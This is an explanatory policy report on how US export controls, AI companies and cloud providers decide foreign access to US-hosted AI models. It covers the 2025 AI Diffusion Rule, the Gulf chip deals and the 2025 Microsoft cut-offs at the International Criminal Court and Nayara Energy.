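# The Say of Non-US Governments and Firms in Decisions on Their Access to US-Hosted AI

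## Who controls access to US AI models, and what a say in it would mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make most of them. These companies usually sell access over a network and keep the model on computers that US companies control. Such a model is US-hosted, and anyone abroad who relies on it also relies on decisions by US companies and officials. In 2025 and 2026, several of those decisions cut foreign users off or held the newest models back from them. Governments and firms elsewhere now want to know whether they can take part in such decisions and, if not, how else they can influence them.

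### How a request reaches the model

Take an engineering firm in Lyon whose staff use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to check contracts. An employee types a question, and the firm's software sends the text over the internet to a data centre. Chips there run the text through the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that training has fixed and that determine how the model answers. The answer travels back to Lyon and the parameters stay where they were. At no point has the firm held anything it could go on using if the data centre stopped replying. (A firm that downloads an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the parameters, is better placed: it can run its copy without the maker's continuing permission.)

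The data centre does not have to be in the United States. Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*, a help page for business customers, says the company may route requests to the US, Europe, Asia or Australia by default, but stores the data in the US. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, a guide for developers, customers of the company's own service can choose between "global" processing and processing only in the US, which costs 10% more. There is no European setting. The Lyon firm could instead use Amazon's cloud, where some models come with an option to keep processing inside one region or one wider geography, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*.

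Using a model on Amazon's servers in Frankfurt helps a firm with European data-protection law. It does very little for continuity of access, because Amazon still runs the machines and the firm still has no copy of the parameters. The model is therefore still US-hosted.

### Four deciders

Four parties can end the Lyon firm's access: the model's maker, the cloud provider, the US executive and Congress.

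The maker controls access through its contract. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit use in certain regions, including China, and in September 2025 the company extended the ban to firms elsewhere that are controlled by owners in those regions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50% ownership, direct or indirect. If a Chinese group bought 60% of the Lyon firm, the firm would lose access to Claude even if it continued to operate exactly as before. The announcement explains that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate, but it includes no procedure for a subsidiary to contest its treatment.

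A cloud provider controls the machines and the customer's account, which it can suspend. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) put sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds at 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, up from 11% in 2023. A cloud provider can also affect users indirectly, because it supplies computing power to the model's maker. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that this reliance could harm its own access to computing power.

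The US executive's main tool is export control, law that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign people or places. Congress granted the authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and grants or refuses licences. BIS publishes most of its controls as rules that apply to every exporter, but it can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately. Mondaq (2026), a legal-news site, describes growing use of these letters, including some to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. The customers who could lose the product have no part in the correspondence and may never see the letter.

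Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it had safeguards against uses such as hacking infrastructure. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model but, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, drops some of the safeguards and goes only to selected partners. An is-informed letter led Anthropic to withdraw both models worldwide three days after the release. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter rested on a power in the 2018 Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets BIS tell a particular person that a licence is necessary.

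The executive can also ask companies to limit access without issuing an order that anyone could challenge. Mondaq cites reports that the administration requested a staggered release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations.

Congress, the fourth decider, can widen or narrow the executive's powers by statute. The Remote Access Security Act is the bill that bears most directly on hosted models, and its purpose is clear only once the reader knows how existing law defines an export.

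### What counts as an export

An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any body not incorporated in the United States. The Bureau's *What is a deemed export?* also exempts "protected individuals", including refugees.

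Suppose the Lyon firm sends a French engineer to Boston on a work visa, and an American colleague shows her controlled source code. Under the BIS rules, the colleague has exported the code to France, even though nothing crossed a border. If the engineer were a US permanent resident, this would not be an export. Those rules count only her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The separate rules for arms are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, they treat the release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

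The deemed-export rule covers source code "but not object code", the compiled form that a computer executes. A foreigner in the United States may therefore run a program without being allowed to read its source code. A request to a hosted model doesn't fit neatly into either category. The user runs the model without seeing inside it, much as with compiled software, but the model's answer may itself contain technical knowledge. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of controlled items. An answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might well count as technology under that definition.

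How much follows from this depends on whether the export is the model's answer or access to the model. If it is the answer, only certain answers need a licence, and a maker with reliable filters could go on serving foreigners. If it is access, every foreign user needs permission, whatever they ask. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that a transfer could then take place with both the model and the user on American soil. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls the question unsettled. Past practice favours the narrower view. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a January 2026 note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, states that BIS did not consider providing cloud computing services to be an export.

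The House of Representatives passed the bill that month by 369 votes to 22. Lawfare takes the vote as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover foreign use of American software over a network. The bill would let BIS regulate "remote access", meaning a foreign person's access over a network to a controlled item located elsewhere, whenever the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. In the debate, printed with the bill's text in the Congressional Record (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), supporters talked almost entirely about China. One cosponsor, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the definition concerned persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The printed definition names no country, so a French firm is a foreign person under it just as a Chinese firm is.

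The same bill requires the Secretary to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations and their likely effect on the US economy, but it specifies that the committees' approval is not required. It gives foreign users and allied governments no similar right to be informed. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, reported that the bill was awaiting action in the Senate's banking committee after the House vote.

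### Degrees of participation

People who ask for "a say" in such decisions can mean different things. The planner Sherry Arnstein made this point about American city programmes in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranked forms of involvement from manipulation up to citizen control. A ranking with fewer levels suits decisions on access to AI.

The lowest level of say is notice, where someone tells the Lyon firm before its access ends, ideally with enough time to move its work elsewhere. The next level is reasons, an explanation specific enough for the firm to answer. Consultation requires the decider to hear those affected before deciding, but the decider may then ignore what it heard, which is why Arnstein classed consultation on its own as tokenism. A seat lets a representative attend the meeting and see the agenda and papers. A vote gives that representative a formal share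 in the outcome, which may be tiny or amount to a veto.

An appeal lets someone ask a different body to overturn the decision. It fits awkwardly as the top rung because it comes after the decision and does not require any of the other rungs. A firm with no seat but a quick appeal to an independent court could easily be better off than a government with one vote in forty.

Consultation is the minimum that counts as representation in the strict sense of a recognised right to be heard before a decision. Notice and reasons are useful but fall short of it. A minister's phone call to a friendly official in Washington also falls short, even if it works, because the official has no obligation to take the next call.

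### Leverage and outside options

Much of the influence that foreign governments and firms do have comes from leverage, the ability to harm the decider's interests through market rules, lost sales or control of something the decider needs. An Economist leader of June 2026, reprinted in The Straits Times as *AI has granted America vast new powers*, mentions two needed inputs, Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips, and Taiwanese chip factories. These give the Netherlands and Taiwan something to bargain with, but they don't directly help a firm in Lyon.

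The threat of lost sales may give foreign customers a more general source of leverage, but less than their share of users suggests. Anthropic (2025) reported that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. Reuters found, however, that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of the company's $4.6 billion in 2025 sales, which leaves somewhat more than $1.5 billion for the rest of the world. The first figure covers only consumers while the second includes businesses, and the company has grown so fast that both shares may have changed since.

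The standard terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more weight, but easy exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who would have complained most effectively leave. Hirschman saw this happen to Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though shippers could switch to lorries. The most demanding customers left, and managers who could fall back on public money hardly felt the loss.

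In American AI, too, one party loses the revenue and another makes the decision. If the Lyon firm cancels its subscription, Anthropic loses money and BIS does not. The firm's exit can pressure the executive only indirectly, through whatever Anthropic says to the government on its own behalf.

Exit also requires an outside option, meaning a substitute that a user could turn to if access ended. Open-weight models are the obvious candidate, but running them takes computing power, and the Economist leader estimates that the United States has perhaps 15 times as much of it as Europe. The leader also gives an older example of an outside option restoring access. The United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear-weapons programme after the Second World War and resumed cooperation in the 1950s, once Britain had developed its own technology.

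*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, offers an explanation for why one country holds so much of this power, though it predates these models. It argues that global networks in finance and communications tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from its traffic (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). To do either, the state needs the hub on its territory and also laws and agencies that can direct the companies running it. The United States has both for AI, with a handful of model makers and cloud companies under its jurisdiction and an export-control bureau that can bind any of them by letter. Farrell and Newman also expected heavy use of a chokepoint to drive other countries to build ways around it, so this power may weaken as the United States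 uses it.

Cut-offs can be compared by asking the same questions about each: who decided, who outside the United States learned of the decision or spoke to the decider beforehand, by what right they did so, whether anyone could have the decision reviewed, and what eventually changed it. Asking by what right separates representation from a favour, since a government may receive the same warning as a courtesy or under a treaty. It is usually hardest to establish what changed a decision. When access returns after foreign governments have protested, the protests may have worked, but the company may also have fixed the fault that officials complained of, or American customers may have objected more strongly.

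## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the country deals that followed

A country with enough advanced chips can run open-weight models at home or train its own, so it has an alternative if a US company ends its access. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed those chips across most of the world. BIS never enforced the rule, but foreign governments and firms could read and respond to it, which they could not do with the chip deals that followed.

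In the rule's official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that capable models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS also expected large economic benefits if the right organisations held the models securely. Through the rule, it tried to decide which organisations those were, based mostly on where they had their headquarters.

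### Who could buy how many chips

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text in an archive of AI policy documents, lists 18 favoured places besides the United States. Ten are EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). The others are Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based and operating there could import chips without a numerical limit. BIS would by default refuse sales to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

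All other countries fell in between and got a quota. This middle group included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and 17 EU members. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17, which include Poland, Portugal and Austria.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, the main limits are as follows.

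| Limit | TPP | H100 chips, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders for one buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790 million | just under 50,000 |
| The same country after giving Washington assurances | up to 1.58 billion | just under 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

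Approved companies' chips did not count against the country's quota.

### The same data centre in France and in Poland

If a French company planned a data centre with 10,000 H100s near Lyon and a Polish company planned an identical one near Warsaw, each would need about 160 million TPP.

The French company would have signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies based outside the favoured group without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. Its supplier could then have shipped those chips, and the next 10,000, without a licence.

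The Polish company's order was far above the small-order limit, so its supplier would have needed a licence. BIS would have presumed approval as long as Poland's quota lasted, but this order alone would have used a fifth of it. Five projects of that size would have exceeded the quota, after which BIS's policy was to refuse licences. Building near Lyon instead would not have given the Polish company the French company's exemption, because the exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it built.

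The Polish company could also have applied for its own approval, with the larger allowance at the bottom of the table. It would have had to meet US federal security standards, give BIS a list of current and potential customers, report twice a year and explain how it could verify that the chips had not left Poland. The rule's example of such a check was timing how long signals took to reach nearby servers. Poland's government would also have needed an arrangement with Washington, and the company could have lost its approval if either government ended that arrangement.

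A large American cloud company with a "universal" approval could build in Poland without a licence for each shipment, provided it kept no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any single country outside the favoured group and no more than 25% in all of them together. Much of Poland's growth would therefore probably have come through the companies it already depended on. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, predicted that the limits would slow even that investment and warned that countries in Poland's position might have to import the most advanced models.

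### Holding a model and using one

The rule also created a control on the parameters of closed models, those whose makers keep the parameters private. It exempted any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, that threshold would have risen and more closed models would have become exempt.

Sending a controlled model's parameters abroad required a licence or an exception. Companies based in the 18 favoured places could generally receive them, while BIS would presume denial of licence applications for companies based anywhere else. For example, a French company could have kept such a model in a secure facility in Warsaw, but a Polish company there would probably have been refused a copy.

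The rule would not have noticeably affected users who sent questions to a hosted model. Its guidelines for approved data centres did not restrict access over a network, and would have done so only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States. BIS addressed foreign use in June 2026, in the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and that letter had no comment period.

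### What outsiders asked for

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule as an "interim final rule", which an agency can put into force before collecting comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. BIS accepted comments until the same day, so that those affected could study the rule and respond before it bound them. Anyone could comment, including foreigners. This falls short of representation in the strict sense because BIS had already settled the text and the country list, although it could still have amended both before anyone had to comply.

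BIS (2025) counted 67 American and foreign comments in total, which is not many for a rule that, according to the European Parliament, limited exports to 120 countries.

European industry bodies responded to the invitation. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, had a response ready for its members to endorse on 9 May. It objected to the "tiered and inconsistent approach" to EU member states. The Czech Confederation of Industry asked BIS to replace its new list with the country groups already in its regulations, which would save companies compliance costs.

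Others objected outside the comment process. In January, PTI, a Polish society of computing professionals, wrote to the American embassy. In its *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), PTI conceded that the limits did not yet affect any specific AI project in Poland, but called the rule a threat to research, defence and the wider economy. It argued that NATO members facing Russian hybrid attacks needed modern technology for everyone's security.

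The European Commission's technology and trade chiefs protested on the day the rule was announced. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and said they had already shared their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to engaging with the next one. So the Commission was heard to some extent, possibly before the rule was published, but the administration went ahead anyway.

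In February, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission about the single market. Their question was justified, because a French data centre that kept its promise to BIS would have had to turn away a Polish laboratory that wanted to train a frontier model, even though the two countries are supposed to trade services freely.

### Why the rule fell

On 13 May 2025, two days before the comment period closed, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. DIGITALEUROPE had submitted its response only four days earlier. The comments probably did not decide the matter.

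The change of president clearly mattered a lot, since the Biden administration heard Europe's objections and still published the rule, while the Trump administration withdrew it. But the withdrawal was not certain in advance. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a note of 30 January, the law firm Gibson Dunn expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating Trump officials.

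American companies lobbied against the rule too. According to eeNews Europe, the Commission joined protests by Nvidia, which called the rule "sweeping overreach", and by the Semiconductor Industry Association. BIS's announcement put American innovation and the burden on companies first, which Kharon, a trade-risk research firm, read as siding with industry's criticisms. The bureau then added that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The law firm O'Melveny summarised this as a concern about the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. The Commission could count that statement as a success, though it is easy for an administration to criticise its predecessor's policy.

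Foreign governments and American chipmakers both wanted the Diffusion Rule withdrawn in 2025, so its withdrawal doesn't show whose objections mattered. A later rule is more informative because their interests differed. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that the chips would be diverted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exception for recipients with an American headquarters or parent, provided their suppliers report to BIS each month. A Malaysian data-centre company now needs a licence that an American competitor operating in Malaysia does not. BIS may think American owners are less likely to divert chips, but the 2025 withdrawal still looks to me more like a response to American companies than to foreign governments.

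### Withdrawn, but still law

Lawyers have described the rule's status after May 2025 in different ways. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says BIS rescinded the rule in 2025. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) wrote a year after the announcement that the rule "remains legally in effect".

Pillsbury was right about the law. Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission in one version of its announcement and "initiated" one in the other. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule that Congress was entitled to review. Commerce told the GAO that it had only begun the process and that the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepted this but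 held that a blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to both houses of Congress before it took effect.

BIS had told exporters it would not enforce the rule, but the limitation period for export violations is five years, and the law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their sales against the rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a BIS rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model parameters, but kept the worldwide reach of controls on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. The Diffusion Rule had stayed on the books, unenforced, for eighteen months after its announced withdrawal.

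### Deals with the Gulf states

Meanwhile, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments. It agreed to send chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and both agreed to invest in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* cites reports that the licences, granted to Nvidia and the chipmaker Cerebras, required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar the buyer spent at home. The article says such terms would double a buyer's costs, which is a slight overstatement because the second dollar buys an asset that may earn a return. The buyer still needs twice the capital, which Gulf states with large investment funds can provide more easily than most countries.

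The two governments had more influence here than any commenter had on the Diffusion Rule, since there would have been no deal without their agreement. That influence came from the money they brought, and no law entitled them to negotiate. Their influence may weaken, since they cannot bargain with money they have already spent on American data centres.

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered turning this approach into a general rule. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* describes a draft under which foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments. For 200,000 or more, the department considered requiring investment in US data centres or security guarantees. Tom's Hardware adds that buyers would have had to admit American inspectors. Officials sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew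 it on 13 March, before any public comment period, so foreign governments could learn its terms only from press leaks or friendly officials. Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* quotes the department's promise not to return to the "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous" Diffusion Rule.

The Commerce Department received public comments on the American AI Exports Program, through which it promotes sales of American AI abroad. One came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington research group, which recommended partnerships with Ukrainian firms because their AI systems had proved effective in strikes on Russia and American forces could learn from them. An American organisation was making Ukraine's case, based on what the United States would gain.

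### A published rule or an invitation

For a country like Poland, the Diffusion Rule had advantages over deals like those with the Gulf states. Polish officials could look up their quota, see what would double it, and compare their treatment with Germany's. Polish companies could file objections without asking their government to raise the matter in Washington. Other countries had no docket where they could comment on the Gulf deals, even though a large sale to one buyer can affect how long others wait for chips.

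The Diffusion Rule also left room for bargaining, so it differs less from the Gulf approach than it first appears. A country could double its quota by giving assurances, and its companies could win approval only if its government reached an arrangement with Washington. But the rule stated the most that any country in the middle group could gain through assurances. Under the Gulf approach, a government learns the terms by negotiating, if Washington is willing to negotiate at all.

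Poland also did better when the United States dropped the rule. Its quota never bound anyone, and no EU member is among the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026. A transparent rule can be bad for those it covers, and Poland gained less from the right to comment on this one than from its withdrawal.

The five countries in the new rule are in a similar position to Poland's in early 2025, but with less time. BIS gave exporters four months before they had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, while the new rule took effect on publication, apart from some transitional relief. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Any objections from governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's will go to BIS, but BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

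## Two cloud cut-offs in 2025, at the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

When the US government blocks a chip sale, the buyer loses future supply, but a cloud customer can lose its existing email overnight. In 2025 this happened to the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the court in The Hague that tries people for war crimes and similar offences, and to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. Both used Microsoft's cloud, which supplies email and document storage and also hosts thousands of AI models. American sanctions led to the cut-off at the court, and European sanctions led to the one at the refiner. An organisation that rents an AI model through the same cloud depends on the same provider, so the remedies these two users had or lacked matter for AI as well.

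### The prosecutor's email

President Trump sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, by executive order on 6 February 2025, a few months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions forbid Americans and American companies to give Khan money, goods or technology. According to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info, offenders risk up to twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

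The Associated Press reported on 15 May that Khan had lost his email (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft (2025) replied on 28 May, in a statement to Danish media, that it had been in contact with the ICC since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, since Khan lost an account while the court as a whole kept its service. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, neither Microsoft nor the court would explain who disconnected him.

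Microsoft has since changed its explanation. In June 2025, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had suspended the account and described this as a decision made in consultation with the ICC (Satariano and Smialek, 2025). In February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's". The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that the MPs did not accept this. One of them, Martin Wrigley, pointed out that Khan had no reason to stop using the account. Milward answered that the court can switch its own users on and off, as Parliament's digital service can with MPs.

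The court may have cut off Khan's access itself, but its supplier faced criminal penalties for serving him, so it is hard to call that a free choice. Microsoft's policy also changed afterwards. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* cites a German magazine report that Microsoft's lawyers now regard the company as merely the provider of a technical platform. On that view, customers decide which employees get an account, and Microsoft would not intervene in a similar case again. This change implies that the ICC did not make the first decision alone.

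The new policy could protect other sanctioned officials, because US law forbids Microsoft to give sanctioned judges email but doesn't forbid the court, which is not an American company, to do so. But this is an interpretation by Microsoft's lawyers, and the US government could reject it.

### Lobbying over the scope of the sanctions

The court had no right to a hearing before the President signed the order, but some foreign influence seems to have worked. In an email to the Dutch senator Gala Veldhoen, *Deskundigenbijeenkomst 26/5* (2025), a Microsoft lobbyist concluded from the Dutch minister Ruben Brekelmans's answers in parliament that the planned sanctions had been much broader and that the Dutch government had helped to narrow them. Microsoft had held similar talks in Washington, and according to the email, it continued to serve the court because the sanctions were narrowed.

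A lobbyist has an obvious reason to credit lobbying. Still, a host government and a large American exporter were asking for the same thing, and that is about as much support as a foreign user can hope for. Britain, Khan's home country, did less, at least with Microsoft. A minister told Parliament on 10 June that the government had not discussed the account with the company, in an answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *International Criminal Court* (2025).

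The narrow scope was a concession that Washington could take back. By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's officials. Reuters had reported in September that Trump was considering sanctions on the whole court. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that such sanctions would "bring things to a halt". An unnamed source told the same site that some governments were warning Washington about the harm to American companies from lost sales. Dutch ministers were meanwhile talking to the court's suppliers to prevent overcompliance, where a nervous company cuts off more than the sanctions require.

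### Changing the court's software

On 31 October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Office software was probably easier to replace than the prosecutor's evidence systems. The prosecutor's office keeps evidence on RelativityOne, a cloud platform from a Chicago company, under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million. It stores more evidence in eVault, from a Boston company, and uses machine learning to sort the information that witnesses and governments submit online.

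Staff had begun backing up evidence early on because they feared Microsoft would have to stop working with the court. In early 2026 the court was still a Microsoft customer, and outsiders couldn't tell how far its move to OpenDesk had progressed. OpenDesk may keep the next sanctioned official from losing access to email, but it would help the court much less if the sanctions affected all of its American suppliers.

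### Nayara's suspension and lawsuit

The European Union sanctioned Nayara over its ownership on 18 July 2025, as part of the eighteenth package of sanctions against Russia. Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, holds 49.13% of Nayara, and according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), a consortium that includes a Russian investment group holds another 49.13%. S&P Global estimated that Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of its fuel stations.

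Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's Outlook, Teams and cloud storage. Nayara argued that its licences were valid, that it was an Indian business, and that Microsoft should have given notice. Staff turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara’s digital tool access after EU sanctions*, Rediff could handle new messages but not recover the old emails and files, which Microsoft still held.

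Nayara went to the Delhi High Court under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a judge order temporary protection while a contract dispute goes to arbitration. Nayara blamed "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the European sanctions. On Monday 28 July, Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav formally called on Microsoft's Indian subsidiary to respond. Microsoft restored the service on Wednesday, before the next hearing.

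According to Yadav (2025), the judge saw no need to keep the case open once the service was back, and let Nayara withdraw its petition with permission to return to court if the problem recurred. No judge decided whether the suspension had been lawful. Nayara then announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour (WorldECR, 2025), which overstates the outcome.

The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but Microsoft was also talking to the European Union, which had imposed the sanctions. *Microsoft restores services to sanctioned* quotes a company statement that mentions "ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity". European officials may have told Microsoft that it could keep serving an Indian customer, in which case the lawsuit sped up a restoration that was coming anyway. People outside those talks cannot tell how much the lawsuit and the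 talks each contributed.

Nayara's other problems continued. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that the refinery had cut its output because it was short of storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

### Why a court in Delhi could help

An Indian judge could give orders to the Indian company through which Microsoft sells in India. That company has to answer a notice from the High Court, and the court can punish it for disobedience. Nayara also had a contract to sue on, and the judge had no Indian sanctions to weigh against that contract because the sanctions were European.

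It helped Nayara at least as much that the sanctions were not American. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and business done there. They cover Microsoft's Irish and other European subsidiaries, which may explain the company's caution, but not its parent company in Washington state. Microsoft could therefore probably arrange to comply with Indian authorities without breaking EU law.

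If the United States had sanctioned the refiner, the judge could have issued the same notice, but the American parent would have risked prosecution by restoring the service. I expect it would have let its Indian subsidiary pay the fine. A Dutch court would have faced the same problem if Khan had asked it to restore the email account.

A home court is most useful against a provider that has gone further than any law requires. If Microsoft misread a sanctions list and suspended the Lyon firm that uses Claude for its contracts, a French judge might have the service restored within a week. The firm would still have to overcome the terms of its agreement with Microsoft, since cloud providers usually reserve a right to suspend customers for legal reasons. A French judge has no power over an official in Washington, so the firm would have to challenge an official's order in American courts.

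### Microsoft's promise to go to court

On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the news about Khan's email, Microsoft promised European governments that if any government, including the US government, ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order, in court if necessary. It added this promise to its standard data-protection terms in September 2025.

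The clause covers fewer customers than the announcement might suggest. Microsoft says it covers the European Commission and the national, federal and regional governments of the EU, countries joining the EU, Britain, Norway, Switzerland and a few smaller states. It does not cover the Lyon firm, which is a private company, Nayara, which is outside Europe, or the ICC, which is an international court and is not on the list. Even if the court were listed, an order against one prosecutor is hardly an order to suspend cloud operations.

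Microsoft's promise is useful to a covered government, such as the Polish finance ministry, because a company with money, good lawyers and standing in American courts would sue to block an order. It does not guarantee continued service, because an order normally stays in force until a judge pauses it or strikes it down, and Microsoft would have to comply in the meantime or risk penalties. The ministry would also not get its own hearing, and Microsoft would be arguing its own case rather than the ministry's.

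Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, cited the company's record in court to support the promise, including four lawsuits against the Obama administration and a Supreme Court win for immigrant employees during Trump's first term. Directions on Microsoft (2025) objected that the promise works only as long as the government obeys its courts, and that Smith had not addressed what would happen if it didn't.

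### What the European board can decide

Microsoft also promised that a board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres under European law. The board took office on 26 June 2025. According to a Microsoft overview for customers, the board's members are employees of Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, the Irish company that owns all of Microsoft's data-centre entities in Europe. They therefore work for the business they oversee, which belongs to the American parent. Shareholders can generally remove directors under Irish law, so the parent could replace a board that defied it with other Europeans.

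Microsoft describes the board's job as oversight and lists no power to refuse an instruction from headquarters. If headquarters ordered a data centre in Frankfurt to shut down, the directors could presumably still ask for legal advice, point out that the shutdown would break European law, and tell local staff to wait. Microsoft's staff in Europe also approve and monitor its engineers' remote access to systems that hold European customers' data, which gives local staff a practical chance to object.

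Microsoft could cut off a customer without shutting down a data centre, by ending a licence or stopping updates. Khan lost one account while the rest of the court went on working.

I don't think the board could hold out against a binding American order, because the order would be addressed to the parent, which would face the penalties. Keeping the machines in Europe doesn't change that. Forrester's *Microsoft Races To Reassure Anxious Tech Execs In Europe* makes the same point about surveillance, where American intelligence orders reach data that a US provider stores in Europe. The board might slow compliance and document a conflict with European law, which would help Microsoft's lawyers ask an American judge to pause the order.

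Microsoft promised to keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court ever forced it to suspend services. In November 2025 it signed an agreement with the German software company SAP, whose subsidiary Delos runs Microsoft's software for German public bodies. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reported that SAP would keep services running for Delos's government clients in emergencies, including foreign sanctions. Public bodies elsewhere in Europe, and companies in heavily regulated industries, are to have the option of moving to a European-run fallback.

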